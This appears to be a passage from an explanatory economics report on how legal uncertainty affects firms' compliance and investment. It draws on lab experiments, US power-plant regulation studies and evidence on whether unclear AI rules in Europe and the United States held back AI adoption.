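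Firms often say that they would accept a stricter rule if it were clearer, and the worked example shows why they might mean it. Facing a standard somewhere between 30 and 70 and a penalty of 100, the firm pays 70. It would be better off with a known standard of 65, even though that is well above the average of 50. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (Baker and Raskolnikov, 2017) gives another reason, which applies when regulators with small budgets pursue only the worst violations. A firm gains nothing by exceeding the standard by a wide margin, but it attracts the regulator's attention if it falls far short. More uncertainty makes both outcomes more likely, so the firm loses. Baker and Raskolnikov also observe that large, well-advised companies lobby for clear rules that are less favorable to them. Their account fits the enforcement policy that Colorado's attorney general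 has announced.

Under that kind of enforcement, vagueness may hurt firms a good deal while barely changing how much care they take. A regulator who saw no change in their behavior could wrongly conclude that the vagueness was harmless. By contrast, *Probabilistic Compliance*, a theoretical article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, finds that when uncertainty falls, firms tend to take more compliant positions and also gain more.

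### What happens in experiments and in real firms

Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, tested the theory in a laboratory by making a legal threshold more and more variable. Participants became more careful than an efficient standard required when the threshold varied a little, and less careful when it varied a lot. This matches the worked example, where a range of 45 to 55 raises care and a range of 35 to 65 eliminates it. Even the smallest variation made individual choices erratic, which the theory doesn't predict.

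People also follow rules when nobody punishes them for breaking them, and vagueness weakens that habit. In *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023) paid American volunteers to move a circle past a traffic light on a screen. The stated rule was to wait for green, but each second of waiting cost the volunteers money, and they knew there was no penalty for breaking the rule. When the light went straight from red to green, 58% waited for green. When it turned yellow for the last three seconds before green, 39% waited. The share who went on red was the same in both cases, so the yellow light affected only people who would otherwise have obeyed.

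The volunteers also copied bad behavior more readily than good. Seeing someone else move three seconds early cut compliance from 58% to 39%, while seeing someone wait raised it only to 64%. Feldman and Harel (2008), in *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms*, likewise found that news of others' non-compliance had a much stronger effect than news of their compliance. In their experiments, however, precise rules and open standards produced similar compliance until participants learned what others were doing. All these studies are of individuals, and a company with a legal department may behave differently.

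The best evidence on firms comes from European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires privacy policies to contain specific items and use clear language. Inspectors can easily check for the items, but readability is a matter of judgment. *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability* (Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, 2024) covers more than 585,000 policies from over 75,000 German firms between 2014 and 2021. After the GDPR, the policies covered about 50% more topics and contained about 80% more text on the required items. Readability barely changed, rising slightly on one measure and falling slightly on the other.

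Firms that had reason to expect an inspection did better on the vague duty. Readability improved more, or fell less, in industries where a data protection authority had taken action before, and in German states whose authorities had larger budgets. A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, and longer policies may be harder to write well. But the differences between industries and states are what one would expect if firms were neglecting a duty they thought nobody would check. Colorado's deployers will face a similar pair of duties from January. Regulators can easily check whether an explanation meets the 30-day deadline, but not whether it is in "plain language", so deployers may well send prompt but unhelpful letters.

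Some firms fall short because they don't know what good practice looks like. *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance* (2018) reports that in an editing task where participants needed guidance, they performed better under specific instructions than under a vague standard. A small clinic buying its first diagnostic system probably needs similar guidance.

### When nobody knows the odds

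The firm in the worked example knows that every standard from 30 to 70 is equally likely, but nobody knows the odds for a new AI statute. Decision theorists use "ambiguity" for any situation where the odds are unknown, which is broader than legal ambiguity. People who prefer known odds to unknown ones are ambiguity-averse. For example, they might bet on a fair coin but not on either side of a bent one.

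*Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?* (Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo, 2017) models managers who are averse to ambiguity and finds that they spend too much on precautions, contrary to earlier results in which uncertainty reduced precautions. *Vague Auditing Standards and Ambiguity Aversion* (2012) divides this attitude into two parts that have opposite effects on care. A pessimistic auditor concentrates on the worst outcome and takes more care to avoid it. An auditor who is insensitive to likelihoods sees little difference between a 40% and a 30% chance of liability, and so has less reason to take the extra care that would lower it.

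Pessimism doesn't always increase care, either. In the version of the example where the firm stops at 66, a pessimist would go on to 70 to remove the last 2% of risk. But a pessimist facing a penalty of 60 and a standard that might be 90 would still take no care, because it would expect to fail at anything below 90, and paying 60 is cheaper than spending 90.

Those who face the same gamble many times have less reason to be ambiguity-averse. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* describes this argument in criminal law, where a prosecutor cares about the overall conviction rate, but a defendant faces a single trial and may accept a harsh plea bargain to avoid that uncertainty. Similarly, an AI provider with hundreds of customers can average its legal risks in a way that a hospital with one triage system can't.

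### Who decides inside the firm

The model also treats the firm as one person who weighs gains against losses. In practice, a compliance officer often has to approve an AI system, and her incentives are different. If she approves a loan model and a regulator later objects, she is on record as having approved it, whereas nobody will add up the profit or the good loans that the bank missed if she rejects it.

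The system that earns 90 carries a 2% chance of the penalty at care of 66, so the firm expects to gain 90 − 66 − 2 = 22. The officer gets none of that gain but most of the blame if the penalty is imposed, so she has good reason to insist on care of 70 or refuse the system. This would push firms towards more care and fewer approved systems than the worked example implies. It may also push staff towards tools they don't submit to her, whose risks would then go unreviewed.

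### Regulators who learn from what firms do

So far the standard has been fixed but hidden, and the firm couldn't change it. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, studied a regulator who doesn't know how much compliance costs and sets the final requirement after watching what firms do. Their main example is the capital that banks must hold. A vague standard gives the regulator information it couldn't have had when writing a rule in advance, but firms that guess too high waste money and firms that guess too low pay to retrofit. Standards therefore work better when the regulator is very unsure about costs and retrofitting is cheap. Regulators do know little about the cost of making AI systems safe, but changing a system already connected to a hospital's records can be expensive.

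A firm large enough to influence the standard may deliberately take less care. Suppose a precaution would benefit the public by 60 and cost a dominant bank 40 now or 70 later. If the bank skips it, a regulator who weighs costs against benefits won't demand it later, because 70 is more than 60. The bank saves 40 and the public loses 60. The regulator could have prevented this by announcing a fixed rule at the start. Small firms can't use this strategy, because none of them alone affects what the regulator infers.

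Caution can also shape the final rule. Kotowski and colleagues point to the Volcker Rule, which limits American banks' trading on their own account. Banks that expect such a ban will avoid some activities beforehand, which makes the regulator more likely to prohibit them. If hospitals avoid a type of diagnostic AI because its legal status is unclear, regulators may similarly conclude that hospitals can do without it.

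## What has been measured about uncertainty in other industries?

A clean test of regulatory uncertainty would compare firms that know exactly what a regulation will require of them with firms that expect the same burden on average but don't know what theirs will be. Economists can't arrange this with real laws, so they look for cases where something close to it happened by chance. Many of the best cases are in the power industry, where pollution controls can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the US government records what each plant emits, and a lawsuit can leave some plants in doubt about a rule that others know they must meet.

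### Coal plants waiting for a court

In May 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule for power plants in 28 eastern states. Coal plants already had to hold a permit for each ton of sulfur dioxide they emitted, and from 2010 plants in the covered states would need two. A plant could prepare by installing a scrubber, which removes sulfur from the exhaust and is expensive to build but cheap to run. It could also buy low-sulfur coal or more permits, which cost little at first but had to be bought every year.

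Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the area the rule covered, went to court to be excluded. In December 2008 the court excluded Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas in. Other lawsuits challenged the whole rule, so no plant could be certain it would survive, but plants in these three states also had reason to doubt it would apply to them. Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared 81 coal-burning units in the three states with 880 in the other covered states and 200 in states the rule never covered. Because the three groups started from different levels of pollution, Dorsey compared how much each group's emissions changed after 2005.

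Compared with units outside the rule, units in the other covered states cut their emission rate by an additional 0.14 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million BTU of fuel, while units in the three doubtful states cut theirs by only an additional 0.01. Among units that had no scrubber in 2004, those in the doubtful states were 12 percentage points less likely than others under the rule to have one by 2009. Their owners seem to have bought lower-sulfur coal instead, although this result is weaker and loses statistical significance when Dorsey compares each plant only with itself over time. The owners also needed more permits because their units emitted more.

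Scrubbers take one to two years to install, and in 2010, after the court ruling, units in Florida and Texas became more likely than other covered units to add one. The sulfur content of coal in Florida, Texas and Minnesota rose again. None of the nine Minnesota units without scrubbers installed one in the next two years, though nine units are too few to support a firm conclusion.

The uncertainty therefore affected both which technology plants used and when they bought it. They chose the option they could abandon, as the theory predicts, and the air was dirtier in the meantime. In the published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), plants facing uncertainty reduced pollution by 13% less on average, and the delay added $124 million to compliance costs.

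The cost estimate is much less certain than the change in behavior. It fell from $386 million in Dorsey's January 2017 draft to $252 million by April. The April calculation multiplied the extra emissions in Florida and Texas by the price of permits, giving $333 million, and subtracted $81 million that Minnesota's plants saved by not building scrubbers they turned out not to need. It left out the interest that plants in Florida and Texas saved by buying their scrubbers later.

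Dorsey checked in several ways whether the three states were simply different. Their plants had responded to an earlier sulfur rule much as other plants did. The gap also remained when Dorsey looked only at companies with plants both inside and outside the three states. It shrank to between 0.06 and 0.08 compared with nearby plants, and to about 0.08 compared with states that had similar politics, where it was no longer statistically significant. Some effect is likely, but the evidence comes from three states, and the effect may be about half the main estimate.

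### How much of the effect was uncertainty?

The lawsuit made the strict rule both less certain and less likely. A plant owner who thinks there is an even chance of escaping a rule expects a lower burden on average, and might put off buying a scrubber for that reason alone.

Suppose a scrubber would save a plant 20 in permits and coal before the court rules, and afterwards another 100 if the strict rule applies or 20 if it does not. If the plant knows the strict rule is coming, it should buy now at any price up to 120. If the odds are even, it should buy now only at a price of 60 or less. At 60, waiting gives up 20 of early savings but avoids an even chance of paying 60 for equipment that then saves only 20. The expected loss avoided is also 20, so buying now and waiting are equally good.

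The even odds cut the highest acceptable price from 120 to 60, but also the average later saving from 100 to 60. A plant certain of a later saving of 60 should buy at any price up to 80.

| What the plant expects after the ruling | Highest price at which it buys now |
|---|---|
| Strict rule, known | 120 |
| Middling rule, known | 80 |
| Even odds of strict or lenient | 60 |

In this example, the lower expected burden accounts for 40 of the fall and uncertainty for 20. Dorsey compared plants in roughly the first row with plants in the third and had none in the second, so the comparison measures the combined effect of a lower expected burden and greater uncertainty when a rule becomes doubtful. Dorsey's model also represents uncertainty as a lower probability of the strict rule, which Dorsey argues is the form policy uncertainty usually takes in practice.

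The rush to install scrubbers in 2010 doesn't prove that plants had been waiting for regulatory uncertainty to end. A plant facing a scrubber price of 90 wouldn't buy one under a moderate rule known in advance, but would buy one as soon as a court confirmed the strict rule.

The size of the response is a better clue to whether plants were waiting for information. Plants in the doubtful states cut emissions by about a tenth as much as other plants under the rule, relative to plants outside it. The court eventually kept two of the three states in, so plants in the doubtful states are very unlikely to have put their chance of being covered as low as one in ten. If they had responded in proportion to the expected burden, they would have cut by more. This suggests that some plants were waiting for information, but doesn't prove it. A scrubber is a single large purchase, so a modest fall in its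 expected value could make many plants drop it at once.

### An estimate that holds the average fixed

*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024) came closer to a mean-preserving comparison by simulating one. It studied a later EPA rule, the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which the agency finalized in 2012 and planned to enforce by 2016. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the rule and sent it back to the agency in 2015, but left it in force. Some states already had their own mercury rules, which few people expected to be struck down.

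The data cover 310 coal generators owned by independent power producers, 217 under the federal rule and 93 under state rules. The economists compared when the two groups installed controls or shut down, and from this inferred how likely owners thought the federal rule was. The estimate is close to 100% in 2012, 74% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and nearly 100% again in 2015.

They then ran their model of the industry twice with the same 79% chance of enforcement, the average of those four estimates. The owners learned the outcome in 2016 in one run and in 2012 in the other. Learning early raised total profits by $1.39 billion, or 2.1%. It also left 3.3% more generators running in 2016 and raised sulfur dioxide pollution by 6.6%, with damage between $652 million and $1.776 billion. The number of generators that installed controls fell slightly, from 13.8 to 13.0.

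Their explanation is that cheap natural gas had already pushed many coal generators close to shutting down. Suppose an owner expects $50 million in future profits and faces an even chance of having to spend $200 million on controls. If it must decide before the court rules, it expects to lose $50 million and closes. If the court rules first, it closes only half the time. An owner expecting $150 million stays open if it must decide first, because it still expects to gain $50 million, but closes half the time if the court rules first. Ending the uncertainty early can therefore cause more closures or fewer, depending on how profitable the firms are.

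This simulation separates uncertainty from stringency better than the other studies here, because the average chance of the strict rule is the same in both runs. But its results depend on the model. The 43% estimate for 2014 has a margin of error from about 8% to 78%. The state rules were also often weaker than the federal one, and the economists had to estimate the difference in cost, which they put at $571 million per generator, along with the rest of the model.

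### Laws and subsidies that might not last

Many US states require electricity suppliers to get a set share of their power from renewable sources. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, asked whether investors responded less to these laws in states that had repealed an earlier law opening their electricity industries to competition. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed such competition laws, and eight later repealed them.

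Fabrizio's 2011 presentation covered 49 states from 1990 to 2010. After a state adopted a renewable requirement, annual investment in new renewable capacity rose by an average of 176 megawatts where there had been no repeal and 63 megawatts where there had. After controlling for electricity prices, politics and other differences, Fabrizio found that the requirement had no clear effect in the states with a repeal. In those states, investment to meet demand created by the state's own law was lower, but investment to meet demand from the wider region was not. This supports the idea that investors distrusted the state's law rather than disliked the state.

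The weakness is similar to Dorsey's. An investor who thinks a state may repeal its renewable law expects revenue under that law to be lower on average as well as less certain. An earlier repeal is also only a rough sign of what investors believed about a different law, and there were only eight repeals.

In Norway, developers had a reason to delay building small hydropower plants because the government was discussing a subsidy called green certificates. Fleten, Heggedal and Linnerud, in *Climate policy uncertainty and investment behavior*, studied 214 licenses to build such plants between 2001 and 2010, and interviewed the owners of 185. A license gave its owner five years to start building, and usually five more on request. One developer with a plant that might already be profitable was "waiting to see what the government has up its sleeve". A model that included the value of waiting explained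 owners' timing better than one that only compared benefits with costs.

The possible subsidy would have given these owners a reason to delay even if they had known it was coming. Politicians had promised that plants built from 2004 onwards would qualify for any later subsidy, which should have removed the reason to wait. But the promise does not seem to have reduced the risk that owners perceived.

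Fear of losing a subsidy can speed up investment. The theoretical paper *Feed-in Tariff Contract Schemes and Regulatory Uncertainty* shows that investors need less profit before they build when a cut in support becomes more likely or larger, because they gain by building while the old terms are still available. An exemption for existing AI systems could hasten their deployment in the same way.

### Why newspaper indexes mix uncertainty with stringency

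Studies of whole economies cover far more firms but measure uncertainty less precisely. Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, found that US companies invest much less when an index of policy uncertainty is high. The index combines newspaper coverage, the number of expiring tax laws, and disagreement among economic forecasters, according to Purdue University (2017), where Gulen teaches. The effect was significantly stronger for firms whose investments are hard to reverse and for firms that depend on government spending.

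The first of those differences is the most useful result, because the option value of waiting predicts it. The overall relationship is harder to interpret. The index gives every firm the same value at a given time, and it tends to be high when the economy is in trouble, which is itself a reason to cut investment. It also doesn't separate doubt about taxes from doubt about regulation. Palikhe, Schaur and Sims (2024), in *Environmental Policy Uncertainty*, narrowed the topic by counting articles that mention both the environment and uncertainty, and found that investment fell in the industries most sensitive to environmental policy.

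Even a narrow index can rise because stricter rules are on the way. Bettarelli, Furceri and Pisano (2026), in *How economic and policy uncertainty shapes the stringency of climate change policies*, studied 37 countries from 1990 to 2020. They measured uncertainty by how often analysts used the word "uncertainty" and its variants in country reports, and the strictness of climate policy on a scale from zero to six. When uncertainty rose, carbon taxes and emissions trading became stricter. A rise in uncertainty of about 40%, like that of the 2008–09 recession, went with an increase of about 0.55 points on that scale. They found no significant effect on emission limits or on subsidies for green technology.

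The proposed explanation is that carbon taxes hurt voters in the short run, but in a turbulent year voters can't easily tell the tax's effects from everything else that is going wrong, so governments lose less support for introducing one. The pattern held only in full democracies and was stronger under weak governments.

An uncertain year may also be a year when a stricter carbon price is coming, which makes it hard for researchers to tell which of the two a firm is reacting to when it cancels a new factory or starts developing cleaner technology. The problem therefore affects studies that find firms doing more as well as those that find firms doing less.

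### Firms that act despite the uncertainty

Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009) found that German power companies did not postpone major investments under the EU's emissions trading system, although its rules were far from settled. The companies wanted to secure scarce resources before their competitors, make use of assets they already had and relieve pressure from governments and the public. These are case studies without a comparison group, so they can show why firms did not wait, but not how many would have invested more under clear rules.

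*Waiting or Acting*, by Jiawei Wang in *Management Science*, provides the main statistical evidence against the idea that firms wait when regulation is uncertain. Wang measured uncertainty with Konstantinos Gavriilidis's index, which tracks articles in eight leading US newspapers between 2000 and 2021 that mention uncertainty, the environment and policy together. When the index was high, polluting firms did more green innovation and more research, and their toxic emissions fell. Wang interprets this to mean that research is worth more when the rule is in doubt, because it lets a firm respond to whatever rule arrives.

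The result could partly reflect stringency. In an earlier working paper, *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firm Pollutant Emissions* (2022), Wang found that polluting firms were also more likely to face EPA penalties and violations when the index rose. A firm that expects a fine has a reason to install cleaner equipment, whether or not it knows what the next rule will require.

*Waiting or Acting* uses two tests to separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of expecting stricter rules. Wang predicts uncertainty from how polarized Congress was in its votes on the environment, and also examines what happened when the EPA proposed the Affordable Clean Energy rule in 2018. The second test is more persuasive because the proposal was a weaker replacement for an earlier plan to limit carbon emissions from power plants, so fear of stricter rules does not easily explain why firms would do more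 green research after it. A divided Congress, however, may also change how strict firms expect the rules to be.

Other researchers find the opposite. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, report that investment and research both fall more at firms with greater exposure to climate change. *Effect of policy uncertainty on environmental innovation* (2022) reports a drop in environmental innovation among 1,026 US firms. Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty and Innovation in Renewable Energy*, find that uncertainty reduces green patents more than other patents, and that the effect is larger in countries with weaker environmental rules.

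*Policy Uncertainty Reduces Green Investment*, by Wang, Wurgler and Zhang, is the best-designed of the studies that find uncertainty discourages investment. It uses the fact that local subsidies in China respond to air pollution, which depends on the weather. Firms in cities where changeable weather made subsidies less predictable did less green research, applied for fewer patents and employed fewer researchers. Because the weather doesn't depend on how strict politicians want to be, this design isolates the effect of uncertainty better than a newspaper-based index does.

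Both results could be right. A polluter facing a possible rule may do research to prepare for it, while a firm that needs a subsidy to make its research profitable has less reason to start when the subsidy is unpredictable. But this doesn't explain why Gavriilidis and colleagues find that research falls at exposed firms, so whether threatened firms do more or less research remains open.

### What should carry over to software

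Gulen and Ion's finding suggests that unclear rules will delay a subscription to a hiring tool, which a firm can cancel next month, much less than a scrubber, which is a permanent part of one power plant. Unclear rules could still delay a diagnostic system that a hospital has to build into its patient records, since the hospital can't recover most of that spending. Evidence from medical device approvals and privacy law is more relevant to AI than evidence from power plants.

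The preference for flexible options should carry over well to AI, because it depends only on one option being easier to abandon than another. But for the coal plants, the irreversible option was the safeguard, equipment that would have made them cleaner. They postponed installing it and kept burning coal while they waited.

Something similar could happen with AI even when the software is cheap to replace. An employer can start using a ranking tool immediately but delay the bias audit until the state defines which tools its law covers. If the audit has to follow one statute's definitions, the employer can't recover its cost when those definitions change. Testing the tool on the employer's own past applicants is a safer investment because the results are useful under almost any rule. The power-plant data do not show that AI deployers behave this way.

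Fabrizio's result also applies to spending on AI compliance. Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect, so firms there may hesitate to spend on whatever the second one requires. The hesitation should be greatest for work that is useful only in Colorado, and smaller for testing and records that would also meet California's requirements.

It also matters who pays for a mistake. In Dorsey's study, the emissions gap was about 0.24 at plants that sold power in a competitive market and under 0.1 at plants whose regulators let them recover the cost of equipment from customers. A deployer should likewise be less cautious about buying an AI system if it could pass the cost to someone else after abandoning the system.

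The finding that early clarity kept old coal generators open probably doesn't apply to AI. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimated that closing a generator cost its owner $327 million, and the closure was permanent. A firm that drops an AI tool while the law is unclear can usually buy it again once the law is settled.

The Norwegian hydropower owners' distrust of a political promise suggests that promising to protect early adopters may not stop firms from waiting. Firms have better reason to trust the EU's grace period for existing high-risk systems, because it is in the AI Act itself. But the EU has already amended the Act's dates once, and a firm deciding whether to deploy before the deadline has to consider that it might do so again.

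## Have unclear AI rules reduced AI adoption?

Unclear rules have probably held back some firms that were already considering AI, especially before 2025. The effect looks smaller than that of a lack of skills, and no study has cleanly separated it from the effect of strict rules. The best causal evidence is a randomised experiment from 2019, but it recorded only what managers planned to do. The evidence on real events is weaker on cause. From roughly strongest to weakest, it comes from a sudden ban in Italy, comparisons of Europe with the United States, share prices and surveys of firms, but only the surveys count how many firms use AI.

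### The managers' experiment

In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) surveyed American managers online in August 2019. They received 2,610 responses and kept 1,245, from managers in health care, retail and wholesale, or transport at businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager first read that early adopters of AI were already benefiting from it, then read one of five further texts, assigned at random.

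The control group read that companies would need to think about safety, bias, privacy and transparency, with no mention of any law. A second group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in Congress that would make firms disclose how they built their AI systems and report the systems' effects to a government agency. A third read about the agency that oversees their own industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care. A fourth read that existing laws on negligence, employment and civil rights already apply to AI. The last group read about a California privacy law that was due to take effect in 2020.

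The managers then said how many business processes, from zero to ten, they would use AI in over the following year, and how they would divide an AI budget. They chose 3.4 processes on average, and reading about the bill lowered that number by 0.55, or 16%.

| What the managers read about | Planned uses of AI | Share of AI budget for strategy |
|---|---|---|
| General AI bill | Down 16% | Up 3 points |
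| Their industry's own agency | Smaller fall, not significant | Up 2.2 points |
| Existing law | Down by somewhat more than 16% | Up 2.7 points |
| Privacy law | Down, but significant only with full controls | No change |

The managers did not plan to cut their total AI budgets. They planned to spend a larger share on developing a strategy, which took about 15% of the budget on average, and a smaller share on training staff and buying packages from outside vendors. This partly fits the theory of waiting, in which a firm pays for information and postpones commitments. The planned cut in training fits less well, because trained staff would be useful under almost any rule.

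The experiment tested the prospect of regulation, not uncertainty about it. Most of the texts gave 2020 as the year the rules would start, so that managers would not assume different dates. A manager who planned fewer uses of AI after reading about the bill may have expected compliance to be expensive. The texts did not hold that expected cost fixed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

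The text on existing law comes closest to testing the effect of uncertainty, because it described no new rule. Lee and colleagues attribute its effect to uncertainty about how old laws apply to AI. That is plausible, but a manager who had never thought about lawsuits over AI would also have learned that using it was riskier than it had seemed. This would have raised the manager's expected cost of using AI along with the uncertainty.

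It is also unclear why the agency texts had a weaker effect. Managers may be less deterred by rules from a familiar regulator because they can guess how it will behave, but some of the texts also described milder rules. The text for transport firms described a regulator that wanted to remove barriers to innovation, and transport was the only industry where reading about regulation did not reduce planned AI use.

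Firms with revenue under $10 million cut their AI adoption plans more than larger firms did. All four texts also led managers to rate safety as more important, but nobody checked whether these managers went on to choose safer systems.

The same four researchers published a later version in 2022, with Cuéllar as first author. Their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, acknowledges that the findings concern managers' intentions rather than their actions. The sizes of the effects are now mostly of historical interest because the managers answered three years before ChatGPT appeared, when using AI in a business process usually meant commissioning a project. Many firms now begin with a subscription they can cancel.

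### A sudden ban in Italy

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. Few people could prepare for the order, so its effects are easier to isolate than those of a law that legislators debate for years.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT by comparing programmers in Italy with those in other European countries. They tracked more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Italians also used tools that get around internet blocks more often.

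The halving is not a reliable estimate of the ban's effect. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of more than 36,000 GitHub users by the same economists, found that the effect depended on experience. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks.

The ban is an awkward test of the effects of uncertainty, because the order was strict, its immediate effect was clear, and the main unknown was how long it would last. Both papers also measure the work of individuals, whereas a firm deciding whether to build a chatbot into its customer service might have reacted very differently to seeing a regulator switch one off overnight.

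The workarounds are probably the most useful finding. A programmer who reached ChatGPT through a tool that hides the user's location was still using AI, but an employer or regulator would find that use harder to see. A sudden legal change can therefore reduce scrutiny of AI use without much change in the use itself.

### Europe and the United States after the AI Act proposal

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In between, firms knew that a strict law was likely but not what the final version would require. Researchers have therefore compared Europe after the proposal with the United States, which had no equivalent law on the way.

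Data on start-ups suggest that the EU's proposed AI Act discouraged new AI companies. A 2025 thesis used Crunchbase, a database of young companies and their funding, to follow more than 55,000 AI start-ups founded between 2005 and 2023. After the proposal in April 2021, AI start-up formation in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States, and the result held up in several checks.

The EU's relative fall could also reflect faster growth in the US. ChatGPT, made by an American company, launched in November 2022, midway through the period after the proposal. If founders and investors in San Francisco responded to it faster than those in Berlin, the EU would have fallen behind regardless of its law. The proposal also raised the expected cost of running an AI company in Europe while making that cost uncertain, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

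The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, offers at best weak evidence that uncertainty is the explanation. It had only a slight and temporary effect on AI start-ups when it began to apply in 2018. The law was strict, but its text had been final for two years, whereas the AI Act was still a draft in 2021. However, the two laws impose different requirements on AI companies, and founders may have already reacted to the GDPR in 2016, when the EU adopted it.

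AI patent applications, by contrast, grew faster in the EU than in the United States. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) compares the average number of applications to the European Patent Office for core AI techniques, such as neural networks, from 2016 to 2020 with the number in 2021. Applications grew by 98% in the EU, 79% in the United States and 102% in the rest of the world. The EU's lead over the United States was slightly larger among patents with inventors or applicants in several countries, a sign of higher quality.

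They also built a "synthetic EU", a weighted blend of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland that had matched the EU's AI patenting before the proposal. The real EU ended up 3.8 percentage points ahead of it. But when they repeated the comparison for countries without an AI Act, gaps of that size were common (p = 0.58), so the EU's lead could easily be due to chance.

The bigger weakness is that the data end in 2021, the year of the proposal, and many of the inventions in that year's applications must have come from research that was under way before April. The figures are reasonable evidence that the proposal did not cause an immediate collapse in AI research, which few people expected. They provide little evidence about the following years, when firms had time to react.

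The researchers also compared research and development spending as a share of the economy, which rose 4% in the EU and 10% in the United States between 2018–20 and 2021–23. The gap had been widening since 2005 and did not widen faster after the proposal. This measure covers all research, so a change in AI research alone might not show up in it.

Tomić and Dragičević also estimate that strict regulation explains about 2% of the long-running gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, with a margin of error that includes zero. They measure strictness with a general index of product market regulation, which doesn't cover AI rules or how clear any rule is. They treat their AI result as the joint effect of regulation and public investment, since the EU was promoting AI and computer chips while it drafted the AI Act.

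The start-up and patent results need not contradict each other. Large established companies file many patents and can pay lawyers to follow a draft law, so they may have carried on while some founders gave up or moved. Approvals of AI medical devices showed no sustained change after the proposal either. But all three measures cover AI providers, and a European bank or employer choosing among existing products could have been more or less cautious than the companies that made them.

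### What share prices add

Investors also react to regulation, and their reactions can be dated exactly. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how much listed companies talked about AI on their quarterly calls with analysts from 2009 to 2024. The measure is the share of words and word pairs in a transcript that are AI terms, such as "machine learning". A second version counts only AI terms that appear in the same sentence as a word linked to regulation.

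In Shen's theory, small firms that are just starting with AI mainly have opportunities ahead of them. Large firms that already depend on it have more to lose from a change in the rules, so investors should demand a higher return for holding their shares. When Shen gave large companies more weight, the tenth of firms that talked most about AI did have stock returns about 1 percentage point a month higher than the tenth that talked least. When every firm counted equally, the difference was slightly negative and not statistically significant.

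This is weak evidence about regulation because the result depends mostly on firm size. Large technology companies could have earned high returns over those years for many reasons, including profits that kept beating expectations. Shen partly answers this objection by finding a smaller gap in option prices, which reflect what investors expect rather than what happened. But most companies scored zero too often on the measure built on regulation words for Shen to sort them into groups. In a regression that counted all firms equally, those with higher scores earned lower returns, the opposite of what regulatory risk should produce.

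The stock market's response to President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, is better evidence. Over the next ten trading days, shares of the firms that talked most about AI did 1.84 percentage points worse than shares of those that talked least. The gap shrank when Shen left out the largest firms. Investors apparently thought the order was bad news for companies with large AI businesses, but they may have been reacting to the new requirements it announced rather than to uncertainty about the details.

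Share prices don't measure AI adoption. A company's shares can fall while it keeps installing AI at the same rate, and its managers may not know that investors see a regulatory risk.

### The reasons European firms give

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks firms with at least ten employees whether they use AI. The share that do rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). Eurostat also asks some firms that don't use AI to choose their reasons from a list that includes a lack of clarity about the legal consequences. The share choosing that reason is the closest thing to a large, regular measure of how unclear firms find the law.

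According to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), 11.1% of EU firms had considered AI and decided against it. Of these, 70.3% cited a lack of expertise, 53.6% unclear legal consequences and 52.7% worries about data protection. Unclear law was therefore a reason not to use AI for about 6% of all EU firms, compared with about 8% for lack of expertise.

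*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) gives the full list for larger firms, with each item as a share of all firms of that size.

| Reason for not using AI, 2025 | 50–249 employees | 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Lack of suitable data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
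| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Ethical concerns | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| AI not useful | 2.1% | 1.6% |

More of these firms cited unclear law than cost or missing data, and large firms cited it slightly more often than medium-sized ones. This may be because large firms, which have more lawyers, examine the law more closely, or because they are considering riskier uses.

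These figures give a rough ceiling on the effect. If every firm that cited unclear law had started using AI once the law was clear, the share using it in 2025 would have been about 26% instead of 20%. That estimate is too high because firms could give several reasons, and those that also cited a lack of expertise would still have needed people who knew how to use the system. At most 30% of the firms that had considered AI, or 3.3% of all firms, can have cited unclear law without also citing a lack of expertise.

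The ceiling leaves out two groups of firms. The first is the roughly 69% that neither used AI nor had considered it, some of which may have dismissed the idea because they had heard the law was difficult. The second is firms that used AI but avoided particular uses. For example, an employer that rejected software for ranking applicants but paid for a chatbot to write advertisements counts as a user, and Eurostat does not ask why it rejected the software.

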